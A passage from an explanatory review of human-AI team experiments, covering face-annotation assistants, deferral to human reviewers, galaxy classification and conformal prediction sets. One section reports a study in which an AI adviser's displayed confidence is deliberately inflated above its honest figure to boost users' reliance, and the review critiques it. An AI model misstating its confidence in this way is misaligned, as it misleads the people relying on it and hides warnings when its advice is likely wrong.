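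The result also depends on how many of the videos show stalls. Half of the test videos did, but in the ordinary game only a fifth of vessels are stalled. If all the players recognised stalled and flowing vessels as often as they did in the test, their accuracy in the ordinary game would be 0.2 × 72% + 0.8 × 81% = 79.2% with the assistant that rarely misses stalls. With the one that rarely raises false alarms, it would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 84%, which is also 79.2%. The first assistant would then be better only if a missed stall did more harm than a false alarm.

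When the job is to hide people's faces in a video, missing a face is worse than boxing something that isn't one, because a face left unblurred in a single frame can identify someone throughout the video. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in 30-second videos. *Recall* is the share of real faces that get a box, and *precision* is the share of boxes that contain a face. The F1 score combines the two.

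The researchers first watched annotators at work in two pilot studies. They found that accepting a correct box takes no effort, deleting a false one from the whole video takes two clicks, and adding a face that the AI missed can take clicks in frame after frame. This adds a third action to the accept-or-solve model, rejecting, which takes much less effort than solving. It suggests that the AI should propose too many faces and leave the annotator to delete the false ones.

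Xu and colleagues split the annotators into three groups of 26 and gave every group the same 24 videos. One group had no AI. The second had a "restrained" AI, which used only detections with at least 80% confidence. The third had a "zealous" AI, which started from every detection above 1% confidence and then removed duplicates and faces that appeared for fewer than ten frames in a row.

| Group | F1 of the AI alone | F1 of the final work | Hours per video |
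|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained AI | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous AI | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

Both AI-assisted groups achieved complementarity. Annotators with the zealous AI took 20% less time and reached higher recall than those with the restrained one, although the zealous AI had the lower F1 score on its own. The time savings came from videos with two or more faces on screen. The zealous AI sped up both novices and veterans, while the restrained one sped up only veterans.

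After two to three weeks, all three groups annotated 12 more videos without AI. People who had used the zealous AI were as fast as those who had never had help. People who had used the restrained AI were slower than both, mainly because novices were slower. This group also found a smaller share of the faces than former users of the zealous AI, mainly because veterans missed more. Xu and colleagues suggest that weeks of reviewing videos with missing faces had lowered this group's standards, an effect that offline evaluation cannot detect.

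The two AIs also used different software to follow a face from frame to frame, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the balance between misses and false alarms. The researchers had designed the zealous AI's software around annotators' habits, while the restrained AI's was a standard tool for automatic use. The significance tests also treat each video as a separate data point, although each person contributed up to 24. The difference in speed is large enough that it would probably remain significant under a stricter test. The effects on later work are less certain, with p-values mostly between 0.01 and 0.05 even under these lenient tests.

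### Overstating confidence

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) changed only the confidence displayed with an adviser's recommendations, not the recommendations themselves. Participants answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities in photographs, spotting sarcasm in online comments, or guessing a person's income level from census data. They marked each answer on a slider that also recorded how sure they were. They then saw the advice as a marker on the same slider and could move their own marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants.

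The researchers fitted a behaviour model to about 7,900 answers from 246 people. One small neural network predicts whether a person will move the slider after seeing advice, which people did about half the time, and a second predicts how far. Both use the person's initial confidence, the advice's confidence, whether the person and the advice agree, and personal details such as age and education.

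They then looked for the display that would lead to the best final answers according to this model. Let z be the log-odds of the honest confidence p, that is, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The displayed confidence is

1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, this is the honest figure. A larger α exaggerates the difference between confident and hesitant advice, and a larger β raises all the figures. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, an honest 60% appears as 80%, and 80% as 92%. The best fit had a large β, so users saw fairly high confidence even on hesitant advice. This adviser counts as team-trained because the tuning objective includes people's expected decisions, although the researchers tuned only two numbers and no underlying AI model.

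The behaviour model predicted that inflated confidence would raise people's final accuracy by 1.9 points if the advice was right 79% of the time, and by 3.1 points if it was right 85% of the time. For the live test, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new US participants per task and randomly showed each one honest or inflated confidence. Accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks. They repeated two tasks with 50 British participants each, and inflating the confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 points on the paintings task and 1.7 on the cities task, or 5.2 overall.

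The advice on those two tasks was right about 89% of the time, so the prediction of 3.1 points is the closer comparison. The live gain was larger but imprecise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 9 points, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 8.7 points, which includes the prediction. The effect on accuracy across both countries was significant (p = 0.009). In a further test on paintings with 100 Americans, advice raised accuracy by 12.8 points with inflated confidence and 10.2 points with honest confidence. This 2.6-point advantage was smaller than the British gain of 8.5 points on the same task.

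This further test also casts doubt on the need for a behaviour model. Some participants saw the same near-certain confidence on every question, which could not help them judge which answers to trust. After the researchers adjusted for people's initial answers, this group gained about as much from the advice as the group with the fitted display (29.1 points against 28.5, compared with 19.0 for honest confidence). All these results fit the simpler explanation that almost anything that made people follow the advice on paintings more would help, because the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone were right 64% of the time. Even with inflated confidence, people reached only 83%, so they would have done better to copy every answer. Inflated confidence would do harm where users are more accurate than their adviser.

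The display misreports the AI's confidence, and Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that this can mislead users. They say the method is not ready for practical use, but argue that people don't absorb what a figure like 70% means, so a higher one may nudge them towards the right amount of reliance. In Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, Zou described overconfident AI as "more beneficial for the human user".

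But people use a confidence figure for more than choosing an answer. A doctor may also use it to decide whether to order another test, and inflating the figure removes the warning when the advice is most likely to be wrong. The benefit also may not last. Participants never learned which answers were right, and the behaviour model does not allow for users changing over time. Users who get feedback would notice that advice marked 92% is wrong one time in five and could start to discount it. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that about five confident errors can lower trust, which suggests that this could happen quickly.

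### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

The fitted display raises every confidence figure but keeps the figures in the same order. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much this order matters. They use the term *metacognitive sensitivity* for how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

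Sensitivity differs from calibration, which is whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. An AI that is right on 66% of cases and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to reject. Developers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence figures. Rescaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

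Li and Steyvers worked out how accurate an ideal user would be. Suppose she is right with probability c on every case and accepts the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than hers. The AI is right with probability θ. On the log-odds scale, its confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, with their centres d standard deviations apart. Her final accuracy is then

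c · [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ · [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2, logit means log-odds, and Φ(r) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below r. The left-hand term covers the cases where she keeps her own answer, and the right-hand term covers the AI's correct answers that she accepts. The AUC equals Φ(d/√2).

In the live experiment, 110 people each watched 100 three-second animations of coloured dots and named the most common colour. In each round, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. Each person worked with one of five AIs, whose accuracy and sensitivity the researchers had set by hand. The predictions below come from putting each group's unaided accuracy into the formula.

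| AI accuracy | AUC | People before advice | Predicted after advice | Live result after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the AIs with 66% accuracy, raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.99 should have added about 16 points for an ideal user. Real users gained 11 points, roughly two-thirds of the predicted benefit. The task was simple and users got feedback after every answer, which are good conditions for learning what the confidence figures meant.

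The AI with 55% accuracy led to better decisions than three of the AIs with 66% accuracy. This result from live users supports the idea behind the made-up loan example, that a less accurate model can lead to better team decisions. But developers may rarely face such a clear choice. When Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of language models on a reading test, accuracy and AUC correlated at 0.84, so more accurate models were usually also better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

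An AI's stated confidence may also need to fit the user's own confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a card game in which about 400 people, in four groups, guessed the colour of a card from a partly visible pile with an AI's help. The researchers varied the fit without retraining the AI, by biasing which cards people saw to change their confidence. The study builds on a theoretical result that poor alignment between the AI's and the user's confidence limits how good the decisions can be. A follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), used data from two human-subject studies to show that a learner that assumes perfect alignment can find good decision rules more efficiently, even when alignment is imperfect. This analysis was offline and did not test how people respond to a retrained adviser.

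### Updates that introduce new errors

Users who have learned when to trust an adviser may trust it wrongly after its developers update it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions about them.

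Their remedy is an extra penalty during retraining. If L is the new model's ordinary loss on a case, its total loss on that case is

L + λ · 1{old model was right} · L

Cases that the old model got right have a weight of 1 + λ, where λ is chosen by the developer, and all others have a weight of 1. Unlike Mahmood and colleagues' weights, these do not depend on the users. The penalty protects every case that the old model got right, because any user might have learned to trust the model there.

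Bansal and colleagues tested the penalty offline, on predictions of reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. Without the penalty, models retrained on 5,000 examples instead of 200 performed better overall but got right only 40% to 76% of the cases the old models had got right. The penalty could raise that share with little loss in performance up to a point, after which the loss grew.

To find out whether new errors harm real users, the researchers built CAJA, a web game set on an assembly line. Crowdworkers use advice from an AI called Marvin to decide whether objects are defective. The true answers are random, so players cannot get better at the task itself, but they can learn when Marvin is wrong, which might be on every blue square, for example. Accepting Marvin's advice earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. Players can also press "compute", which always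 gives the right answer but earns nothing. Marvin starts at 80% accuracy, so always accepting its advice earns nothing on average, and players profit only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players the update was compatible, so a Marvin that used to fail on all blue squares might now fail only on small ones. For others the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. Compared with players whose Marvin stayed the same, those with the compatible update earned more, and those with the incompatible update earned less because they had to relearn when it was wrong.

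The payoffs make this result likely. A player who knows Marvin's errors perfectly earns an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single new error costs 16 cents, which is more than the entire gain. Players could still earn more with the updated model if errors cost less or the model stayed in use for longer.

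The researchers also set Marvin's errors by hand, so the game shows that incompatible updates can hurt people but does not test models trained with the penalty. Players could learn when Marvin would be wrong only because the errors followed a simple rule. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes a player whose Marvin failed on small circles. She learned to override it on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and realized only after about 45 rounds that it failed on both. When Marvin's errors were partly random, players improved very little with practice.

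Real models' errors seldom follow such a simple rule. Most of the Stall Catchers players could not say which kind of vessel their assistant got wrong more often, even after 80 videos with it. Users who have not learned the old model's errors have less to unlearn, so both the harm from incompatible updates and the benefit of the penalty are probably smaller outside the game.

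## Experiments with people who receive the cases a model defers

In the live tests described so far, people saw every case and made every final decision. Three experiments on deferral, each with about 200 participants, test whether people's accuracy changes when they know that a model has passed them a case, or when the deferred cases are an unusual mix.

### Distorted photographs

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) used 1,200 photographs of everyday things in 16 classes, such as airplanes, bears and boats. Visual noise in the photographs made them about equally hard for people and for the AI. An earlier group of 145 crowdworkers had labelled them. For each photograph, the researchers kept the correct answer and one crowdworker's answer, picked at random. They used 60% of the photographs for training and set aside 20% (240) for the test.

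The system contains two neural networks. One names the object and learns from the correct answers, like any standard model. The other predicts whether a person would name the object correctly, and learns from the crowdworkers' right and wrong answers. For each new photograph, the system compares the first network's confidence in its own answer with the second network's estimate of the chance that the person is right, and defers if the person's chance is higher. The team training therefore affects only which photographs the system defers, and the network that names objects did not learn to specialise in the ones people find hard.

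The researchers recruited 196 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Everyone labelled 20 photographs without being told the correct answers. The first group's photographs came from the deferred set, and they knew that an AI was deciding which ones to pass on. They saw five extra photographs that the AI had labelled. The second group's photographs also came from the deferred set, but nobody told them about the AI's role. The third group's photographs came from the whole test set.

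| Group | Photographs | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1–5) | Self-efficacy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told about deferral | Deferred set | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Not told | Deferred set | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| People alone | Whole test set | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The AI alone scored 75.8% on the whole test set and 60% on the deferred set. Hemmer and colleagues combined the AI's answers on the photographs it did not defer with the first group's answers on the deferred ones. The team's accuracy was 80.0%, so the team shows complementarity.

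The researchers conclude that delegation by an AI improves people's performance. But people working alone saw different photographs from the other two groups, and the system defers photographs that it predicts people will get right. On the deferred photographs, people were 24.5 points more accurate than the AI, and the team's overall lead over the AI alone was 4.2 points. These figures imply that the system deferred about 17% of the 240 test photographs, or some 40. If people get 84% of those 40 right and 64% of the other 200, with or without delegation, they will score 67% on the whole test set, which is what people working alone scored. The choice of photographs could therefore explain the difference of about 17 points without any change in people's behaviour.

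An easy run of pictures could still have encouraged people and made them a little better. Hemmer and colleagues could check this by comparing the second and third groups on the deferred photographs. People in the third group must have seen three or four of these each, which makes roughly 200 answers in all. If the second group did better on them, the mix itself must have helped. Hemmer and colleagues could also use the crowdworkers' stored answers on the 40 photographs to compare the live results with what offline evaluation predicted. The paper reports neither comparison.

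Hemmer and colleagues explain these gains by self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do the task well. They ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. In their model, being in the first group added 3.44 correct answers out of 20, of which 0.47 passed through self-efficacy. That is about a seventh of the effect, or 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. Even for this share, answering correctly may have raised self-efficacy rather than the reverse, since participants rated their self-efficacy after labelling the photographs. Self-efficacy accounts for much more of the rise in satisfaction (0.29 of 0.34 points). However, one of the three satisfaction questions asked how satisfied people were with their own performance, which is close to a measure of self-efficacy.

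The comparison between the first two groups is fairer because their photographs came from the same set. Knowing about the deferral made a difference of 0.8 points, which was not significant. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval runs from about −3.3 to +4.8 points. So the experiment rules out a large effect, but not one of about 3 points in either direction.

To erase the team's gain over the AI, such effects would have to lower people's accuracy on the deferred photographs from 84.5% to 60%. The small number of photographs is a bigger source of doubt. If we treat the 40 deferred photographs as a random sample of those the system might defer, the interval for the 4.2-point gain is very roughly 1.5 to 7 points. The paper's significance test leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the AI's 60% accuracy on the deferred photographs as exact.

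Fügener, Grahl and colleagues also found, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, that teams do better when the AI hands work to people. Teams did not improve when people chose what to hand to the AI. According to Hemmer and colleagues, the AI in those experiments had not learned what people are good at, so deferral can help even without such learning.

### Wildlife photographs and four messages

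In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) kept the deferred images the same and varied what people knew about them. The images came from motion-triggered camera traps in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of these pictures are empty, often because heat or wind set off the camera. People had to decide whether a picture contained an animal, which could be far away or well camouflaged.

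The AI gives each image x a score m(x) between 0 and 1, its confidence that an animal is present. The deferral rule has two thresholds:

defer x when θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂

With made-up thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, the AI would decide alone on images scoring 0.1 ("no animal") or 0.9 ("animal") and defer an image scoring 0.5. To set the thresholds, a program tries every pair on a grid and keeps the pair with the best team accuracy on stored human labels, subject to a limit on the deferral rate. This tuning takes people's decisions into account only crudely, because the rule defers both or neither of two images with the same score, even if people find one of them easy. Hemmer and colleagues' second network could tell such images apart and defer only one of them.

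On stored data with equal numbers of animal and empty images, individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. Choosing perfectly between the two for each image would have given 99.4% accuracy. The researchers chose a deferral rate of 1%. They estimated that people would then review about 1,000 images a month, taking at most three hours instead of the roughly 300 needed to review everything. Out of roughly 150,000 test images, the rule deferred 1,297. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept but only 57.7% of those it deferred.

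In the live experiment, 198 people on Prolific each judged 80 of the deferred images. Each person saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Nobody told them that the AI had deferred all 80. They had first practised on ten examples, nine of which the AI got right.

Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 images to include equal numbers of animals the AI had found, animals it had missed, empty images it had recognised and false alarms. The AI was therefore right on exactly half of them, and the images were not a typical sample of the deferred set.

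| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Deferral not mentioned** | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| **Deferral mentioned** | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The paper's text gives the two figures on the left and the averages for each row and column, which imply the two on the right.)

Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 5.3. Each image appeared with different messages for different people, so easier images probably don't explain the gain. However, there were only four ways of pairing images with messages. The interval accounts for chance differences between people but not between sets of images.

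Bondi and colleagues think the note made people expect a hard image and concentrate, but they could not check this because they did not record how long people took. People who saw "AI model deferred" on half of their images may also have assumed that the AI could handle the others and looked at those less carefully, in which case part of the 3.5 points would be a loss on images without the note. In real use, a reviewer receives only deferred images, so this contrast does not arise. Hemmer and colleagues' comparison is closer to that situation, and their interval for the effect of knowing about the deferral contains both zero and 3.5 points.

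### Why the AI's prediction hurt

Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy by 2.4 points on average. When there was no note about deferral, the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on images the AI had got wrong.

People followed correct and wrong predictions at about the same rate, but the wrong ones could spoil more answers than the correct ones could improve. People and the AI tend to find the same images hard. With no message, people were right on about 66% of the images the AI got right and 51% of those it got wrong. A correct prediction could therefore improve only the 34% of answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while a wrong one could spoil the 51% that would have been right. The gain of 5.1 points from correct predictions is 15% of the first group, and the loss of 8.7 points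 from wrong ones is 17% of the second. People also followed predictions more when they felt unsure, as in Mahmood and colleagues' behaviour model.

The harm depends on how often the AI is right on the deferred set. If these two effects hold, showing the prediction neither helps nor hurts overall when the AI is right on 8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 5.1) = 63% of deferred images. In the balanced selection it was right on 50%, so the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. In the full deferred set it was right on 57.7%, which would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points. A system that defers more often will usually defer some cases on which the AI is fairly reliable, and showing the prediction could help on those.

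### What 3.5 points are worth at a 1% deferral rate

When the model defers 1% of images, a gain of 3.5 points on those images raises team accuracy by only 0.035 points (0.01 × 3.5), or 35 more correct decisions per 100,000 images. Even perfect reviewers would add only about 0.42 points, because the AI alone would get 57.7% of the deferred images right.

The message could add more to team accuracy than deferral does without it, although both gains are tiny. Adjusting the live results to the full deferred set, where the AI is right more often, puts people's accuracy without the message at just under 60%, only 2 points above the AI's. Deferral would then add about 0.02 points to team accuracy. If the message still raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points, deferral would add about 0.05 points. At a deferral rate of 20%, the same 3.5-point increase would add 0.7 points to team accuracy, but the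 deferred images would be easier on average and the message might have a different effect.

Bondi and colleagues also gave the survey to two experts who work with Serengeti images. Both did better when they knew the AI had deferred, though the four messages affected the two somewhat differently. The researchers don't expect their exact results to carry over to other data or users.

The experiment shows that a few words on the screen can change people's accuracy on a fixed set of images. It doesn't show whether offline evaluation would have been too optimistic or too pessimistic here. To find out, the researchers would need to know how often the stored labels were right on the same 80 images. Those labels came from volunteers on a wildlife website, not from paid participants who had just learned the task.

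### Deferral methods and rare classes

Deferral can also change the mix of classes people see. In 2026, another group of researchers began by studying this offline, testing three standard deferral methods on galaxy images, online posts that might contain hate speech, and the small photographs in CIFAR10H. When one class was rare in the training data, all three methods tended to defer it too often.

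An AI that has seen few examples of a class is usually less accurate and less confident on it. All these methods defer more when the AI looks weak compared with the person, so they send more of the rare class to people.

The mix of classes among deferred cases also depends on the mix among incoming cases. Suppose an AI defers 5% of the class that was common in training and 45% of the class that was rare. If 1,000 new cases are split evenly, people receive 25 cases of the first class and 225 of the second, a 10/90 split. But if 900 of the new cases belong to the common class, as they did in training, people receive 45 of each, because the higher deferral rate offsets the second class's rarity. A very lopsided deferred set is more likely when the AI learned from unbalanced data but works on balanced data, or when it defers all classes equally often and one class dominates the incoming cases.

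### Galaxy images in three mixes

The same researchers then asked 226 people on Prolific to sort 150 galaxy images each into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without feedback. A smooth galaxy fades gradually from its centre, and a non-smooth one has spiral arms, a bar or other visible structure. The researchers set the mix by hand, showing one group equal numbers of each class, another 90% smooth galaxies and another 90% non-smooth. All the images came from the same two pools of 135, so the galaxies of each class were about equally hard for every group.

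All the participants knew from their instructions that a model trained to classify galaxies had judged it better to involve a human for these 150 images. The instructions did not mention the mix. The experiment therefore tests how the mix affects people who know about the deferral, and can't show whether that knowledge matters.

| Deferred set | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy if people did as well as the balanced group on each class |
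|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% smooth, 50% non-smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% smooth, 10% non-smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% | 73% |
| 10% smooth, 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 64% | 66% | 77% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the overall scores.)

People did worse on the class they saw most often. The group that saw mostly smooth galaxies scored 10 points lower on them than the balanced group did, and the group that saw mostly non-smooth galaxies scored about 14 points lower on those. The interaction between the mix of galaxies a group saw and galaxy class was significant (p < 0.001).

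The main effect of the mix was not significant (p = 0.735), but people's accuracy on the images they saw fell from 75% to about 65%. The test gives the two classes equal weight, so people's gains on the rare class largely cancelled out their losses on the common one. A team gets nine cases of the common class for every one of the rare class, so its accuracy depends more on the common class. In a follow-up analysis that left out the class of the image, the mix had a significant effect (p = 0.007).

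The right-hand column of the table shows the accuracy an offline evaluation would predict from the balanced group's answers. Live accuracy was about 8 points lower than predicted when most galaxies were smooth and 11 points lower when most were non-smooth. By the break-even rule, drops this large would erase the gain from any deferral system in which people's accuracy on the deferred cases exceeds the AI's by less than the drop. This is the largest change in behaviour in the three experiments, but it was a response to an extreme mix, which the researchers took from earlier research on visual search, not from the output of a deferral method.

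### Why people did worse on the common class

Psychologists have long known that people who search X-rays or luggage for a rare target become reluctant to report it, and so miss it. This *prevalence effect* would produce errors on the rare class, the opposite of what happened with the galaxies.

The researchers tentatively suggest a *test-taker's effect*. A student who has answered "C" to five questions in a row may doubt a sixth "C" and pick something else, because she expects the answers to be more evenly spread. The galaxy participants' answers fit this kind of expectation. Based on the accuracies in the table, they answered "smooth" about 57% of the time when 90% of the galaxies were smooth and about 40% of the time when only 10% were.

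To support this explanation, the researchers looked at cases where participants switched from one answer to the other. In both lopsided groups, these switches were less often correct after a longer run of identical answers. The balanced group showed no such decline.

However, people with no memory of their earlier answers would show the same pattern. When 90% of the galaxies are smooth, a long run is usually a run of "smooth", so the change that ends it is to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong because few galaxies are non-smooth. A short run is more often a single "non-smooth", and the change back to "smooth" is usually right. If people had the accuracies in the table and each answer were independent of earlier ones, a change would be correct 64% of the time after one answer and 43% after five identical answers. With equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, it would be correct about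 75% of the time in both cases. The analysis of runs is therefore weak evidence for a test-taker's effect.

The lack of feedback may explain the result better. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. Partway through, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People who learned after each dot whether they were right called fewer of the in-between dots blue, as in the prevalence effect. Without feedback, people called more of them blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, but their threshold for saying "blue" did. The galaxy participants seem to have shifted their threshold in the same way as the people without feedback, calling more galaxies "non-smooth" when non-smooth galaxies were rare.

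This account overlaps with the test-taker's effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they give one answer and start to give it more often. This account also predicts that feedback would reverse the direction. Reviewers who found out the right answers would make more of their errors on the rare class. Their overall accuracy might rise, since the common answer is usually right in a lopsided set, but they would miss more of the rare cases, which are often the ones that matter in medicine or fraud detection.

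The reversal may not apply to every deferral task. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, where people look for a target among other things. Feedback after every trial made the prevalence effect larger. Caruso, Fox and colleagues note that in recent search experiments without feedback, the effect shrank or disappeared but did not reliably reverse. Sorting one galaxy in the middle of the screen is more like judging a dot than searching. A radiologist looking for a small tumour, or a volunteer looking for a distant gazelle, has to search, so the galaxy result may not predict how they would behave.

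The simplest remedy would be to tell people the mix of classes, which the galaxy researchers also suggest. Participants who knew the mix could have scored 90% on the mostly smooth set by answering "smooth" every time, compared with the 65% that people managed by looking at the images. But reviewers who know the mix might stop looking for the rare class, and nobody in this experiment was told the mix.

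Mou and colleagues' adaptive method follows each person's recent record, so it might detect that people were doing worse. But it learns only from deferred cases whose correct answers become known, and in many jobs those answers come late or never. In their simulations, people's accuracy also changes on a fixed schedule, regardless of which cases the system defers. In the galaxy experiment, the deferred set itself caused the change, so a system that adapted by deferring different cases would change people's behaviour again.

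### What each experiment compared

| Comparison | What differed | Were the cases the same? | Did people know about the deferral? | Difference in human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemmer and colleagues: not told vs people alone | Which photographs people saw | No | No | +16.6 points |
| Hemmer and colleagues: told vs not told | Knowledge of the deferral | Yes, same set | Only one group | +0.8 points, not significant |
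| Bondi and colleagues: deferral note vs no message | A note on each image | Yes, same 80 images | Only for images with the note | +3.5 points |
| Galaxies: 90/10 and 10/90 vs 50/50 | Mix of classes | Same pools, different shares | Yes, everyone | −8 and −11 points, after allowing for the mix |

Comparisons that use the same cases, or adjust for the mix of cases, show that people's accuracy can change when a model defers cases to them. Knowing about the deferral has a small or uncertain effect, but a lopsided mix of cases can have a large one. The largest difference in the table, 16.6 points, is the weakest evidence that people behaved differently, because the choice of photographs alone can produce it.

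None of the three experiments shows whether a system trained for deferral beats a simple confidence threshold, which defers the cases the AI is least sure about. Hemmer and colleagues compared one trained system with people alone and the AI alone. Bondi and colleagues used a single deferral rule, which was close to a confidence threshold, and varied only the messages. The galaxy researchers compared several deferral methods offline but chose the mix by hand for the live experiment.

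The reason lies partly in what the researchers wanted to know. To test whether deferral changes how people behave, they have to show the same cases under different conditions. Comparing two systems requires letting each select which cases to defer, so the two groups of people will see different ones. Human accuracy then can't show which system is better, because a system can raise its reviewers' accuracy by sending them easy cases that the AI would also have got right. The fair measure is team accuracy over all the cases, including those the AI handles itself.

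One experiment could compare two ways of deferring cases and check the offline prediction for each. Researchers would randomly assign people to work with one of two systems that have the same classifier and the same deferral rate. One system would defer cases based on the classifier's confidence alone, and the other would also use predicted human accuracy. A third group would label all the cases in an ordinary mix, without deferral. The first two groups would show which system makes the better team, and the third group's answers on the cases each system deferred would give the offline prediction for that system. Hemmer and colleagues came close to this design. They had the classifier, the predictions of human accuracy and a group working on the ordinary mix, and lacked only a group that received the photographs a confidence threshold would have deferred.

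## Large experiments with systems that narrow people's choices

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany have tested a system that limits which answers a person can give. The AI rules out the answers it rates as unlikely, and the person must choose from the short list that remains, called a *prediction set*. This is stricter than deferring a case to a reviewer, who can give any answer, or offering advice, which a person can always ignore. The person doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI, as she would with an adviser, even if a rule decided when to show the advice.

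The classifier that produces the list is a standard model, but the whole system counts as team-trained because developers tune the list's length to maximise the accuracy people reach with it.

### How the system builds a list

A classifier gives every possible label a score between 0 and 1. To turn scores into a list, developers need some extra images with known answers, called the calibration set. For each of these m images, they note the shortfall, which is 1 minus the score of the right answer. They sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest, choose a number α between 0 and 1, and take the shortfall in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off q. The list for a new image x is then every label y with

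1 − (score of y for x) ≤ q

In a made-up example with nine calibration images and α = 0.2, the cut-off is the eighth smallest shortfall, because (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8. If that shortfall is 0.85, the list includes every label with a score of at least 0.15. A blurred photograph that scores 0.48 for bear, 0.30 for dog, 0.12 for cat and very little for anything else gets the list "bear, dog". With α = 0.1, the cut-off is the ninth smallest shortfall. If that is 0.90, the minimum score falls to 0.10 and the list also includes cat.

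This method, known as conformal prediction, puts the right answer on the list for about 1 − α of images. The person is bound to get the others wrong. A smaller α makes these failures rarer, but it also makes the lists longer and the choice harder. Team accuracy is the share of lists that contain the right answer, multiplied by how often people pick it from those lists. If 95% of lists contain the right answer and people then pick it 94% of the time, team accuracy is 89%. If longer lists raise the 95% to 99% but lower the 94% to 85%, team accuracy falls to 84%.

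With 120 calibration images there are 120 possible cut-offs, and testing each one on people would be slow. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, speed up the search by assuming that a person who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on any shorter list that contains it, and that a person who misses it on a short list would also miss it on a longer one. For example, if she correctly picks "dog" from "bear, dog, cat", she would have been right with "bear, dog" and wrong with "bear" alone. Each answer settles at least about half of the cut-offs still in question, so roughly seven answers cover all 120.

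Researchers can't check this assumption for an individual, because nobody can see the same image for the first time twice, but it did hold on average. People were more accurate with shorter lists that still contained the right answer, except on easy images, where they were nearly always right anyway. The search also tolerates violations of the assumption. When Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez shuffled the recorded answers to break it on every image, the search found a cut-off that gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

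### The photograph study

In the live study, 2,751 participants from Prolific gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs in 16 categories, much like those in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%.

The best value of α doesn't correspond to one best list length, because the same α gives a single label for a clear photograph and several for an unclear one. A large α can leave the list empty, in which case participants could choose from all 16 categories.

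An earlier version of the method chose α with a behaviour model, which predicted people's choices from the categories they confuse when working alone. This gave a usable system here, but in the new data people did clearly better with the α that the search found from real answers.

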